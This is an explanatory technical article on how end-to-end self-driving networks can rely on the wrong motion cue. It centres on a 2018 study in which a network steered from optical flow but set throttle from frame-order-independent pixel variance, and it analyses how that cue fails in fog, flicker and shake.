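# When end-to-end driving networks respond to the wrong motion cue

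## What is a motion cue, and when is it the wrong one?

An end-to-end driving network is a single neural network that turns a car's sensor data, mainly camera images, into steering and speed commands or a planned path. A motion cue is any pattern of change between camera frames that such a network can use to estimate how the car is moving. Some of these patterns follow directly from the car's movement through the scene, while others merely tend to appear when the car moves. A network can closely match human drivers on recorded journeys using either kind, and the difference may show only when conditions change. In *Motion Selectivity of Neurons in Self-Driving Networks*, Yellapragada, Anderson and colleagues (2018) reported a network whose steering relied on the direction of image motion, while its throttle seemed to depend only on how much each pixel varied over time.

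### From camera to steering and throttle

Conventional self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a route around them, and engineers decide what information passes between the modules. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the end-to-end alternative as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan or low-level control actions. "Fully differentiable" means that engineers can calculate how a small change in any of the program's internal numbers would change its final error, and so can adjust all the numbers together.

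The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. In its narrowest sense, it covers only systems that go straight from sensor data to controls, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Many current systems keep intermediate stages, such as a top-down view of the scene, and train them to improve the final plan. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on models trained on images and text, may also take instructions in words. The narrow form is enough to show how a motion cue gets into a network.

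Take a clip of ten frames from a forward-facing camera, a third of a second at 30 frames per second. Each frame reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. PilotNet, an experimental lane-keeping network that Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, used images 209 pixels wide and 113 high. Ten colour frames of that size come to 708,510 numbers. (PilotNet itself worked from one frame at a time, and a single frame holds hardly any motion cue beyond blur.)

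The first layer of the network passes filters, which are small grids of weights, over the frames. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds the results. If a filter spans two frames, with a weight of +1 on a pixel in the later frame and −1 on the same pixel in the earlier one, its result is the change in that pixel's brightness. A filter that compares a pixel with its neighbour in the next frame can pick up movement in one direction. Later layers apply further filters to these results, combining small patches into larger parts of the scene. In PilotNet, the filter layers produce 10,240 numbers, which the remaining layers reduce to 256, then to 128 and 96, and finally to a path. For the ten-frame clip, the final output is two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle. Engineers don't label any of the intermediate quantities as "speed"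 or "motion to the left", so whatever motion cue the network uses emerged in training.

That training usually takes the form of behavioural cloning: engineers record a human driver and train the network to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. Chen and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

E₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ℓ(π_θ(s), a)

where s is the recorded situation, a is the driver's action, π_θ(s) is the action that the network gives with its current weights θ, and ℓ is a measure of the distance between the two actions. E stands for the average over the recordings. For a network with steering and throttle outputs, *DeepRacing* (2020), a study of autonomous racing, uses half the sum of the squared errors:

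L = ½[(φ* − φ̂)² + (a* − â)²]

Here φ is steering and a is throttle; the star marks the driver's value and the hat marks the network's. If the driver steered 0.10 with a throttle of 0.30, and the network gives 0.20 and 0.50, the loss is ½(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.025. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many recorded examples. The loss depends only on the commands, so two networks that give the same commands in response to different cues in the image receive the same loss.

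### Optical flow and pixel variance

Optical flow is the direction and speed with which each part of the image moves between frames. Pixel variance is how much a pixel's brightness varies across the frames of a short clip, regardless of their order. To show the difference, this invented example uses a single row of six pixels, where a bright spot (brightness 90) crosses a dark background (brightness 10) over four frames.

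| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Frame 2 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Frame 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Frame 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Variance | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

The optical flow of the spot is one pixel to the right per frame. To find it, one has to compare neighbouring pixels in successive frames. The variance needs only one column at a time. For a pixel with brightness I₁, I₂, … I_N over N frames and a mean brightness of Ī, it is

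V = (1/N) Σ (I_t − Ī)²

Pixel 2 has the values 90, 10, 10 and 10, so its mean is 30. The squared differences from the mean are 3,600, 400, 400 and 400, and their average is 1,200.

Playing the frames backwards makes the spot move left, so the flow becomes one pixel to the left per frame. Pixel 2 then has the values 10, 10, 10 and 90, with the same mean and variance as before. Reversing any clip leaves each pixel's mean and variance unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Shuffling the frames does not change the variance either. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the spot jumps two pixels right, one left and two right, so there is no steady flow, but the bottom row of the table stays the same. A lamp that flashes once without moving can also give its pixel a variance of 1,200.

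A moving car produces flow in characteristic patterns. When it drives straight ahead, the image spreads outwards from the point towards which the car is heading. Nothing moves at that point itself, and the flow grows towards the edges of the image. For a simple camera, a stationary object at a distance Z ahead, whose image lies x pixels from that point, moves outwards at about

xV/Z pixels per second

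where V here is the speed of the car. A signpost 20 metres ahead and 100 pixels from the point moves at 50 pixels per second if the car travels at 10 metres per second, and at 100 if the car travels at 20. Outward flow therefore carries information about speed, though mixed with information about distance. Turning has a different effect. As the camera swings to the right, the whole image slides to the left, and for a pure rotation the distance of an object makes no difference to its flow. On a real bend the two patterns add together.

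Reversing a clip of forward driving makes the image contract toward the central point, as if the car were backing up. A reversed right turn looks like a left turn. Pixel variance is the same for a clip and its reversal, so a network cannot use it to determine which way to steer. It could still help somewhat with throttle, which has no left or right, because it measures how much the image is changing.

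### Shortcuts and the tests that miss them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had used location. Shape would also have solved the task, and so would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured one of these rules over the others. *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, concludes that there was therefore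 no reason to expect the network to use shape.

A network that relies on a shortcut passes an ordinary test, because the test pictures contain the same coincidence as the training pictures. The same test reveals plain memorisation, since a network that has memorised its training pictures fails on new pictures of the same sort. Researchers in imitation learning call it causal confusion when a network relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

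Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it encounters in use, exposes shortcuts. Some shifts come from changes outside the car. For a 2017 public demonstration in Las Vegas, Bojarski and colleagues trained PilotNet with recordings made on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. The car drove less well when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. Retraining with more varied data fixed both problems. These failures suggest that the network depended on lighting and surroundings, but they do not identify the cue it used.

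Other shifts come from the network's own driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert who always keeps near the centre of the road. The recordings contain no examples of how to return from the edge, so a network that drifts there has not been trained to recover.

Whether a test can catch this depends on where its images come from. In open-loop evaluation, the network receives recorded images, and engineers compare its commands or planned path with what the human did. In closed-loop evaluation, the network drives, in a simulator or on a road, and its actions change the images it receives next. Suppose a network steers one degree too far to the right at 20 metres per second. On the road, the car drifts about 35 centimetres in the first second, and the next images show the lane off-centre. In an open-loop test, the next images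 still come from the human's well-centred car, so the error has no effect on them. *DeepRacing* found that networks trained directly on steering and throttle drove very poorly once they controlled the car.

Open-loop tests are still widely used because they need no simulator and draw on real traffic. However, another weakness is that they can penalise correct driving. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a turning lane. Merging now and merging a moment later may both be correct, but the test penalises whichever one the human driver did not choose.

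Closed-loop evaluation can also miss a shortcut, as NVIDIA's engineers discovered in mid-2019. They tested PilotNet in a simulator built from real recordings. Whenever the simulated car strayed from the recorded path, the software warped the recorded images to show the view from the car's new position. The warping assumed a flat world, so it distorted anything upright, such as a lamppost. Scores in the simulator kept rising while the real car became less stable. One clue was that networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator wherever the human in the recording had changed lanes. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the networks were finding the human's path from the distortions, which were present in both the training images and the simulator. They devised a score for this effect, on which 0% means that the distortions have no influence and 100% means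 that the network copies the human's position in the lane exactly. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. After the engineers changed the training target to the centre of the lane, these scores fell below 5% and the car drove well on the road.

A cue need not come from images. Many networks also receive ego status, which is the car's own measured speed, acceleration and turning rate. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, consists of driving straight ahead. In most of those scenes a planner can score well by continuing as before, and Li and colleagues describe ego status as a shortcut there. Speed is a sensible input for planning, but a network can still learn a poor rule from it, so a cue should be judged by how the network uses it.

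### Intended, reliable and fragile cues

An intended cue is one that the designers would endorse if they could see the network using it. For steering, the sideways flow of the scene is a good candidate because it follows from the car's rotation. The designers' approval is a human judgement that is not in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with their example of stars and moons, which most people would classify by shape. An intended cue can still fail. Snow hides lane markings, for example, but engineers who know that the network relies on markings know to test it in snow.

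An unintended cue can be reliable. Tampuu and colleagues describe a car hidden from view at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. An end-to-end network could infer the car's presence from the reflections, although nobody had listed reflections among the things to detect. Tampuu and colleagues reasonably count the freedom to use such cues as an advantage of the end-to-end approach. An unintended cue is a shortcut only if it fails when conditions change.

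The safety problem here arises when a network relies on a cue that is both unintended and fragile, meaning that it fails under conditions the designers could have foreseen, such as a change of weather, lighting, speed or camera. The warping distortions in PilotNet's simulator are a clear case, because no real road contains them. Most cases are harder to classify, because fragility depends on where the car will drive. A cue that works on a dry motorway by day may fail in a city at night, and engineers cannot tell from motorway recordings alone whether it will.

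Using pixel variance to set the throttle is one of these harder cases. The cue is unintended, since nobody specified it and it discards the direction of motion, but it could still be a serviceable measure of the car's speed. It is a fragile cue only if it stops tracking speed in conditions the car is likely to encounter, and if the throttle depends on it enough for that failure to change how the car drives.

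## What did the experiment on steering and throttle find?

In a seven-page paper in the workshop proceedings of the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision, Yellapragada and colleagues claimed that a driving network used pixel variance to set its throttle. They tested whether a network trained only to drive had also learned to detect optical flow. They altered short driving clips in controlled ways and compared the network's commands before and after. They concluded that it detected only the sideways flow that matters for steering. Their evidence for the throttle claim comes mainly from shuffling the frames.

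### The cars and the network

Yellapragada and colleagues do not describe the vehicle in their paper, but other work from the same group does. In the slides of an undated talk, *Studying Autonomous Driving Corner Cases Powered by the Jetson TX Series*, Hornauer and Yellapragada present the same experiment as part of a model-car project with more than 100 hours of recorded driving. In *MultiNet*, Chowdhuri, Pankaj and Zipser (2017) describe what appears to be the same dataset. Human operators drove a fleet of one-tenth-scale cars along sidewalks, trails and unpaved roads, in varied weather and light. Every 33 milliseconds, each car stored a pair of images from its stereo camera, along with the steering and motor values.

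The motor scale runs from zero, full speed in reverse, to one, full speed ahead (about 9 metres per second), so "throttle" on these cars is close to a speed setting. A road car's accelerator pedal controls how hard the engine pulls, so results from the model cars may not carry over directly.

The operators also drove in different styles. Sometimes they followed the path, sometimes they kept a steady distance behind another model car, and sometimes they drove in a "furtive" style, going slowly close to bushes and speeding up where there were none. In the last two styles, the right speed depends on the surroundings as well as the car's current speed. Yellapragada and colleagues do not specify which styles their network learned from.

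These networks could drive, and the main one in *MultiNet* needed no human correction for 92.68% of the time it spent simply following the path on a winding 200-metre loop of sidewalk. It was small, with two convolutional layers (layers of the sliding filters described earlier) and two further layers, and it took two frames from each camera as input.

Yellapragada and colleagues first examined an early network of the same design. They used gradient ascent, which adjusts an input image step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image shows what the unit is most sensitive to. In the first layer, several units appeared sensitive to optical flow and to stereoscopic disparity, the small difference between the left and right views that indicates distance. They found this sensitivity hard to quantify, and the images for later layers were noisier.

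Before the main experiment, the group switched to a network based mostly on SqueezeNet, a compact design for classifying images. Its filters cover only one pixel or a three-by-three patch, too small to show a recognisable pattern. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes when an experimenter varies one feature of what a person sees.

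The 2018 SqueezeNet-based network took ten frames from each of two cameras and predicted future steering and throttle. *Learning to Roam Free from Small-Space Autonomous Driving with A Path Planner* (Hornauer, Zipser and Yu, 2017) describes the most similar published network, which steered a model car at a fixed speed. Its images were 168 pixels wide and 94 high, so ten colour frames from each of two cameras came to 947,520 numbers. It took the frames as separate channels, so its first layer had different weights for each frame. If the 2018 network received its frames in the same way, its design allowed every output to depend on frame order, and any insensitivity to order came from training.

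### Choosing and altering the clips

The researchers labelled each clip with its average steering and throttle. They kept only clips in which the commands stayed nearly constant, both during the clip and over the period the network had to predict, and in which the network predicted those future commands well. For example, the car might hold a gentle left turn at medium speed throughout. Each clip therefore contains one type of flow, which makes the effect of an alteration easier to interpret. The selection leaves out braking, pulling away, and every case where the network was already wrong, so the findings apply only to steady driving that the network handled well.

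Next, the researchers changed the apparent speed. Hornauer and Yellapragada's slides show clips at a third of normal speed and at three times normal speed. The researchers sped up clips by skipping frames. At triple speed, they used frames 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28, so ten frames span 0.9 seconds instead of 0.3. They slowed clips down by adding images interpolated between real frames. At a third of normal speed, ten frames span 0.1 seconds, and six of the ten are interpolated.

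The scenery is almost the same in all three versions, and the flow keeps its pattern across the image, changing only in strength. Taking every third frame triples the apparent speed without adding the blur that driving faster would cause. Any response to the faster clips must therefore come mainly from differences between frames.

The researchers also played clips in reverse and in random order, at both normal and altered speeds. In separate controls, they swapped the left and right camera views or removed the difference between them.

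### How steering and throttle responded

Faster clips raised the throttle and made the steering more extreme, so a left turn became sharper. Slower clips had the opposite effect. The researchers had expected this for both outputs, and at this point both could have depended on optical flow.

Changing the frame order affected the predicted steering but had little effect on throttle. Reversing the clips flipped the steering, although the training data contained no reversed clips. Shuffling the frames left the steering predictions close to straight ahead, whatever the original turn.

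The combined tests had the same result. In reversed clips, steering still grew with speed, but in the opposite direction. In shuffled clips, steering no longer responded to speed in the usual way. Throttle rose in faster clips and fell in slower ones, whether the frames were in order, reversed or shuffled.

Swapping the camera views or making them identical did not change how steering and throttle responded to clip speed. Yellapragada and colleagues suggest that motion influenced the network more than stereo did, and cite earlier evidence that stereo depth is difficult for convolutional networks to learn. Hornauer and Yellapragada's slides are less definite, and list a preference for natural camera differences as evidence of possible stereo sensitivity. Both could be true, since unnatural stereo might shift the commands somewhat while still letting them rise and fall with speed.

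### Which cue fits the throttle results?

These responses support the "variance filters" explanation only if other cues can be ruled out. The table shows how five candidate cues should behave under each alteration, and then what the researchers observed.

| | Clip sped up | Frames reversed | Frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed flow (speed and direction) | Grows | Changes direction | Loses any steady direction |
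| Unsigned flow speed | Grows | Same | Rises, or becomes unreadable |
| Difference between successive frames | Grows | Same | Rises |
| Pixel variance | Grows | Same | Same |
| Static appearance | Nearly the same | Same | Same |
| **Observed steering** | More extreme | Flips | Close to zero |
| **Observed throttle** | Rises | Little change | Little change |

Of the five candidates, only signed flow fits the steering results. The network could have steered without using motion, since the bend of a path is visible in a single image and NVIDIA's PilotNet kept its lane using one frame at a time. But the steering response disappeared when the frames of a clip were shuffled, even though each frame still showed the path.

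Throttle responded to speed, so static appearance can't be the only cue. The reversal result is weak evidence against signed flow. A reversed clip looks like driving backwards, and the motor scale included reverse, but the operators used reverse only occasionally, to stop abruptly, so the training data contained few examples from which the network could learn to tell forward from backward motion. Reversing a clip also doesn't change unsigned flow speed, frame differences or pixel variance, so only shuffling can separate these three.

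The first possible cue for the throttle is unsigned flow speed. When ten frames are shuffled at random, neighbouring frames are on average 3.67 steps apart in the original clip. An object that moved two pixels per frame now jumps about seven, forwards or backwards. A flow detector would either register much faster motion or fail to track the object. The steering result suggests that the network's detectors failed to track it. If the throttle had depended on the same detectors, shuffling should have changed it too.

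Frame differences can be worked out exactly for a simple case. Suppose that a pixel brightens evenly over ten frames, with the values 20, 26, 32 and so on up to 74. In the original order, each frame differs from the previous one by 6, so the average squared difference is 36. After shuffling, any two of the ten values are equally likely to be neighbours. There are 45 possible pairs, and 10 − k of them lie k steps apart, so the expected squared difference is

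(1/45) Σ (10 − k)(6k)² = 29,700/45 = 660

with k running from 1 to 9. This is about 18.3 times the original value. The pixel variance is 297 before and after.

Tripling the speed of the same clip raises each step from 6 to 18 and the squared difference from 36 to 324, a factor of nine. To a network that used squared frame differences, shuffling should therefore have looked like an even larger increase in speed than tripling did. With absolute differences, the factors are 3.67 for shuffling and 3 for tripling. Either way, a throttle that rose when the clip sped up should have risen at least as much when the frames were shuffled, but Yellapragada and colleagues found that shuffling hardly changed it.

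Their other throttle result, that shuffled clips still produced more throttle at higher speeds, does not help to separate the two cues. For any clip of N frames with pixel variance V, the expected squared difference after shuffling is

2N/(N − 1) × V

In a shuffled clip, frame differences follow the variance, and both increase with speed. Only comparing a shuffled clip with the same clip in its original order can distinguish the two.

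That comparison has a weakness, because real pixels do not brighten so evenly. At its top speed, the model car covers about 30 centimetres between frames, so a pixel aimed at gravel or fallen leaves just ahead may show a different bit of ground in each frame. If so, neighbouring frames already differ in brightness as much as distant ones, and shuffling has almost no effect on the differences.

However, full saturation cannot explain the throttle results, because faster clips did raise the throttle. If neighbouring frames were already unrelated, taking every third frame could not make them differ more. Partial saturation is a more difficult case. If, for example, a pixel's brightness had a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring frames, and this fell by the same factor with each further frame, tripling the speed would raise the squared difference by 11% and shuffling would raise it by about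 9%. A throttle based on frame differences would then respond to shuffling almost as strongly as to tripling, but both responses would be small.

Comparing how far the throttle moves under shuffling with how far it moves at triple speed would settle this. If it moves much less under shuffling, frame differences are a poor explanation, even with partial saturation. Yellapragada and colleagues show both results as fitted lines on scatter plots but don't state the effect sizes, so the comparison supports their conclusion without establishing it.

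Even a clean result would not single out pixel variance, because many other measures also ignore the order of the frames. One is the difference between a pixel's brightest and darkest values. Another is how blurred the image becomes when a filter averages all ten frames. This blur increases as the clip speeds up. Any of these measures would produce the same pattern in the table. The evidence therefore points to some measure of how much the image changes, regardless of frame order, and "variance" is best read as a name for that group. Most of these measures also depend on the scene's contrast.

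The network may also have combined cues. For example, it could have set most of the throttle from the appearance of the path and adjusted it using a measure of change that ignores order. The effect of a motion cue failure would depend on the size of that adjustment, which the paper does not give.

### Why sideways flow may be easier to learn

Yellapragada and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the two outputs differ because convolutional filters more easily capture flow that is consistent across the whole image. Steering produces this kind of flow, while throttle affects only the flow that spreads outwards from the centre.

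This happens because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to leftward motion in one corner responds to it everywhere. In a turn, the whole image moves the same way, so the sum of that filter's responses gives a clear signal. On a straight path, the two halves of the image move in opposite directions, so the sum carries little information about speed.

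The image of the earlier signpost moves outwards at 50 pixels per second. If a mirror-image signpost stands on the other side of the path, one image moves left and the other right, so their velocities average to zero. If a right turn then adds 30 pixels per second of leftward motion to both, they move at 80 to the left and 20 to the right. The average is now 30 to the left, which equals the turn's contribution.

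To recover forward speed from flow, the network has to treat both leftward motion on the left side of the image and rightward motion on the right side as evidence of forward motion. Later layers can do this by combining information from different positions, but one filter repeated across the image is not enough. Pixel variance is never negative, so contributions from the left and right halves add up instead of cancelling, and a single rule can work for the whole image.

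The argument makes it plausible that a network would learn a throttle cue that doesn't depend on frame order before it learned to use outward flow. The researchers did not test this. One test would be to train a network with location-specific filters on the same data and see whether its throttle became sensitive to frame order.

### Limits of the experiment

The paper reports on one main network. Two networks with the same design and data can learn different internal rules because training starts from random weights. Chowdhuri and colleagues therefore repeated each of their training experiments eight times and gave 95% confidence intervals. Without similar repeats, readers cannot know whether an order-free throttle is typical of this design or an accident of one training run.

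The training data may also matter. As an extra control, Hornauer and Yellapragada trained networks on forest driving, sidewalk driving or both, and tested some of them in the other setting. They concluded that networks might learn optical flow without explicit training, but that its influence might not carry over between settings. They recommended training networks on optical flow more explicitly.

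The claims about the network's hidden units, those between the input and the output, have less support than the claims about its outputs. Yellapragada and colleagues say they repeated the speed experiment on hidden units and found some that behaved like the steering output and others like the throttle output. They used linear support vector machines, a standard method for classifying data, to pick out the throttle-like units, and found most of them in the middle layers. However, they mention these results without showing them. A unit can also behave like the throttle output without influencing it. To show influence, the researchers would have had to switch off such units and check whether the throttle response disappeared.

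The experiment used recorded clips, and no car drove on the altered images. Hornauer and colleagues did run a driving test with the related fixed-speed network. They trained one version on colour stereo images and another on depth images, both from a plain room with two obstacles, and then tested the car in a cluttered room. The colour version travelled 5.32 metres on average before the trial ended, and the depth version 9.78 metres. This suggests that steering learned from colour images transferred less well to the new room, but the trial did not test throttle because the network did not control speed.

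Yellapragada and colleagues describe the effect of clip speed on throttle as correct, because it went in the expected direction, and present the variance finding as a discovery about how the network works. They do not report a throttle failure. Their experiment did not test whether a throttle controlled this way could produce the wrong speed when image change does not match actual speed. That concern is an inference from their result.

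## How does pixel variance follow speed, and where does it fail?

Pixel variance can indicate speed because each pixel's brightness usually changes more during a clip when a patterned surface moves faster across the image. This relation holds only for small movements, and it also depends on the scene's contrast and texture. By this measure, fog makes a car seem slower than it is, and a flickering light can make a parked car seem to move. A network that used optical flow would avoid some of these errors, but optical flow also has limits. Human drivers, too, misjudge speed when contrast changes.

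### From image motion to variance

The derivation starts from brightness constancy, the assumption that a point on a surface keeps its brightness as it moves across the image. A pixel's brightness then changes only because a different part of the surface comes into view. For a single row of pixels,

∂I/∂t = −v ∂I/∂x

where I is brightness, t is time, x is the position along the row, and v is the speed at which the image moves to the right, in pixels per second. The term ∂I/∂x is the image gradient, or how steeply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. If brightness rises by 2 per pixel towards the right and the image moves right at 10 pixels per second, each pixel darkens by 20 per second.

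If the gradient stays the same throughout a clip of length T, the brightness changes at a steady rate. A quantity that changes at a steady rate s for a time T has a variance of s²T²/12, so

V ≈ (v ∂I/∂x)² T²/12

Squaring removes the minus sign, so the variance is the same for either direction of motion. For the earlier pixel that brightened by 6 per frame over ten frames, the formula gives 6² × 10²/12 = 300, while the exact value for ten separate frames is 297.

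On a real surface, the gradient soon changes, because light patches follow dark ones. The simplest pattern of this kind is a sine wave:

I = I₀ + A sin(k(x − vt))

Here I₀ is the mean brightness and A is the amplitude, half the difference between the brightest and darkest points. The spatial frequency k, in radians per pixel, measures how fine the pattern is. The pattern's wavelength is 2π/k pixels.

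The variance of a pixel equals the average of its squared deviation from I₀ minus the square of its average deviation. Over all positions in the pattern, the first term averages A²/2, whatever the speed. The second term depends on how much of the pattern passes the pixel during the clip. If hardly any passes, the pixel's average stays close to its starting brightness. If a whole wavelength passes, light and dark cancel and the average deviation is zero. Between these extremes, averaging over the clip multiplies the amplitude by sinc(kvT/2), where sinc(u) = sin(u)/u. The second term therefore averages (A²/2) sinc²(kvT/2), and subtracting it gives the mean variance:

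V̄ = (A²/2)[1 − sinc²(kvT/2)]

For small u, sinc²(u) is about 1 − u²/3, which reduces the formula to

V̄ ≈ A²k²v²T²/24

At first, the variance therefore grows with the square of the speed, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to speed. The following values are for a pattern with an amplitude of 40 and a wavelength of 20 pixels.

| Movement during the clip | Mean variance | Standard deviation |
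|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 3 pixels | 57 | 7.6 |
| 6 pixels | 211 | 14.5 |
| 12 pixels | 596 | 24.4 |
| 20 pixels | 800 | 28.3 |
| 24 pixels | 781 | 27.9 |
| 40 pixels | 800 | 28.3 |

Increasing the movement from 3 pixels to 6 almost doubles the standard deviation, but going from 12 to 24 raises it by only 14%. Once a full wavelength has passed, the pixel has gone through its whole range of brightness, so the cue saturates. Between one wavelength and two, the standard deviation even dips slightly, so a faster pattern can produce a lower reading.

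### Contrast, texture and distance

For small movements, the standard deviation is AkvT/√24. Because speed v is multiplied by the other terms, halving the contrast A has the same effect as halving the speed, and a fast, faint pattern can give the same reading as a slow, bold one. Smooth new tarmac would therefore register as slower than gravel if it had less contrast. A coarser texture (smaller k) also lowers the reading, while a longer clip (larger T) raises it. A network that always receives ten frames can learn to correct for clip length, but a camera with a different frame rate would change T and make that correction wrong.

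The image speed v also depends on distance, as in the earlier signpost example. Driving close to a hedge therefore raises the variance even if the car's speed doesn't change.

Saturation can set in at ordinary speeds. For example, a hedge 20 metres ahead might appear 100 pixels from the point towards which the car is heading. At 36 km/h, its image moves at 50 pixels per second, or about 17 pixels during a clip of a third of a second. If the hedge's texture has a wavelength of 20 pixels, the pixel variance is already at 96% of its ceiling, and doubling the speed to 72 km/h raises it only to 97%. If the wavelength is 200 pixels, the variance has barely begun to saturate, and doubling the speed multiplies it by 3.9.

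Real scenes contain many wavelengths, and their contributions to the variance add up when averaged over positions. The contribution from fine textures stops rising at lower speeds than the contribution from coarse ones. Flow is also slower near the centre of the image than at the edges, so the variance there keeps responding up to higher speeds. As a result, the variance of the whole image levels off gradually. In the 2018 experiment, tripling the speed of the clips still raised the throttle, so the network's measure of motion, whatever it was, had not fully saturated at the speeds of a model car.

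### What fog does to the reading

Fog replaces part of the light from a surface with a uniform grey, and the effect grows with distance. For driving simulations, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, modelled the remaining share of the original contrast as

e^(−fd)

where f is the density of the fog and d is the distance. They defined the visibility range as the distance at which a white object appears with 5% contrast. With a visibility of 100 metres, f is about 0.03 per metre, and a surface 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast.

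A system calibrated in clear air to estimate speed from the standard deviation would then estimate 50 km/h as about 27 km/h. This assumes that "100 metres" of visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. If it means the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, the surface keeps 46% of its contrast and the estimate is about 23 km/h. Using the variance would give the same estimate, because the calibration would undo the squaring.

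This idealised calculation assumes that all the variance comes from surfaces 20 metres away, that the image moves little enough to avoid saturation, and that the camera adds no noise and does not boost the contrast of dull images. In a real scene, under the 5% definition, the road 5 metres ahead would keep 86% of its contrast and a building 50 metres away only 22%. The overall error would depend on which parts of the image the network relied on.

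Saturation would make the error larger. If the pattern moves exactly one wavelength during the clip at 50 km/h, its standard deviation is at the ceiling. A drop to 55% of the ceiling then matches the value the system recorded in clear air at about 16 km/h.

An underestimate of speed can make a car slow down or speed up, depending on how its controller works. The 2018 network gave more throttle when the clip looked faster, so a network with that response would give less throttle in fog, and the car would slow down. A controller designed to hold a set speed would instead accelerate to make up the apparent shortfall.

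### Variance without travel

The opposite error occurs when something other than the car's movement changes the pixels. If flickering light makes a plain wall's brightness vary by 10 units above and below its mean, each pixel has a variance of about 50 over complete cycles. The striped pattern in the table had almost the same variance when it moved 3 pixels. A system calibrated on that pattern would register the flicker as steady motion, even in a parked car.

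Camera shake has a similar effect. If the same striped pattern vibrates by 1.2 pixels to either side, its variance is about 55, although the camera ends up where it started. Wipers, rain on the lens, windblown leaves and passing traffic can also add variance while the car stands still. So can electronic camera noise, which is most noticeable in the dark.

These errors can occur together with those from low contrast. At night in fog, the signal from the road weakens but the noise remains, so the speed reading may be too low when the car is moving and too high when it is stopped.

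### Detectors that use the order of frames

A direction-selective detector responds to motion in one direction but not the other, so it must compare signals from different places at different times. The classic design, the Hassenstein–Reichardt correlator, dates from research on insect vision. *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability induced by the structure* (Chen, Mandel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the correlator takes signals from two neighbouring points, filters them differently in time, and multiplies them. A mirror-image half does the same for the other direction, and the detector subtracts one product from the other.

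The bright spot from the earlier six-pixel example shows the effect of frame order. Subtracting the background leaves a spot of brightness 80 at pixel 2 in the first frame and pixel 3 in the second. A simple correlator multiplies the earlier value of pixel 2 by the later value of pixel 3, giving 80 × 80 = 6,400. The mirror-image half gives zero, so the output is +6,400, which indicates rightward motion. Playing the clip backwards gives −6,400. In the shuffled order 1, 3, 2, 4, this pair of pixels gives zero and the next pair gives −6,400, so the detectors no longer give a consistent direction. The pixel variance is 1,200 in all three cases.

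Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, describe a related method. If we stack the same row of pixels from successive frames, a moving spot traces a slanted line, like the diagonal of 90s in the earlier table, so we can detect motion by detecting slant. A filter made by multiplying a fixed spatial pattern by a fixed temporal one has no slant and, as they show, responds equally to leftward and rightward motion. Combining at least two such filters can produce a slanted one.

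The output of a slanted filter still rises and falls as light and dark stripes pass. Adelson and Bergen therefore use a pair of filters a quarter of a cycle apart, square both outputs and add them. The sum, which they call motion energy, stays constant for a steadily moving sine pattern because sin² + cos² = 1. Subtracting the leftward energy from the rightward energy gives a signal whose sign shows the direction. This signal is zero for a stationary pattern and for stripes that flicker in place by swapping light and dark. A detector of this kind would therefore reject some of the flicker that adds to pixel variance. When the slanted filters come from simple pairs, the result equals the output of a Reichardt correlator multiplied by a constant.

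Neither method removes the effect of contrast. Halving the contrast of the bright spot reduces the output from 80 × 80 to 40 × 40, a quarter of the original. Motion energy also depends on the square of contrast, so a surface that keeps 55% of its contrast in fog keeps 30% of its motion energy. *Contrast-Independent Biologically Inspired Motion Detection* lists further problems with the basic correlator. The correlator's output peaks at one speed and falls at slower and faster speeds, and it changes with the pattern's wavelength and with acceleration.

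Chen, Mandel and colleagues measured the effect of scenery by moving panoramic photographs past a simulated correlator. Its average output rose with speed up to about 130 degrees per second and then fell towards zero. At any one speed, the output varied considerably from photograph to photograph. They then made artificial images with the same contrast and pairwise correlations as the photographs but without their more complex structure. With these images, the average output stayed the same, but it varied much less from image to image.

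To get speed from motion energy, a system has to divide out the contrast, a step called normalisation. Adelson and Bergen propose comparing detectors tuned to leftward motion, rightward motion and no motion in the same part of the image. If contrast halves, all three energies fall to a quarter and their ratios stay the same. At high speed or very low contrast, the denominator can become tiny and make the estimate unreliable, so Adelson and Bergen suggest giving such estimates less weight. Pixel variance could also be normalised, by dividing it by the contrast of a single frame. This would remove much of the fog error but not the effects of texture, distance or flicker.

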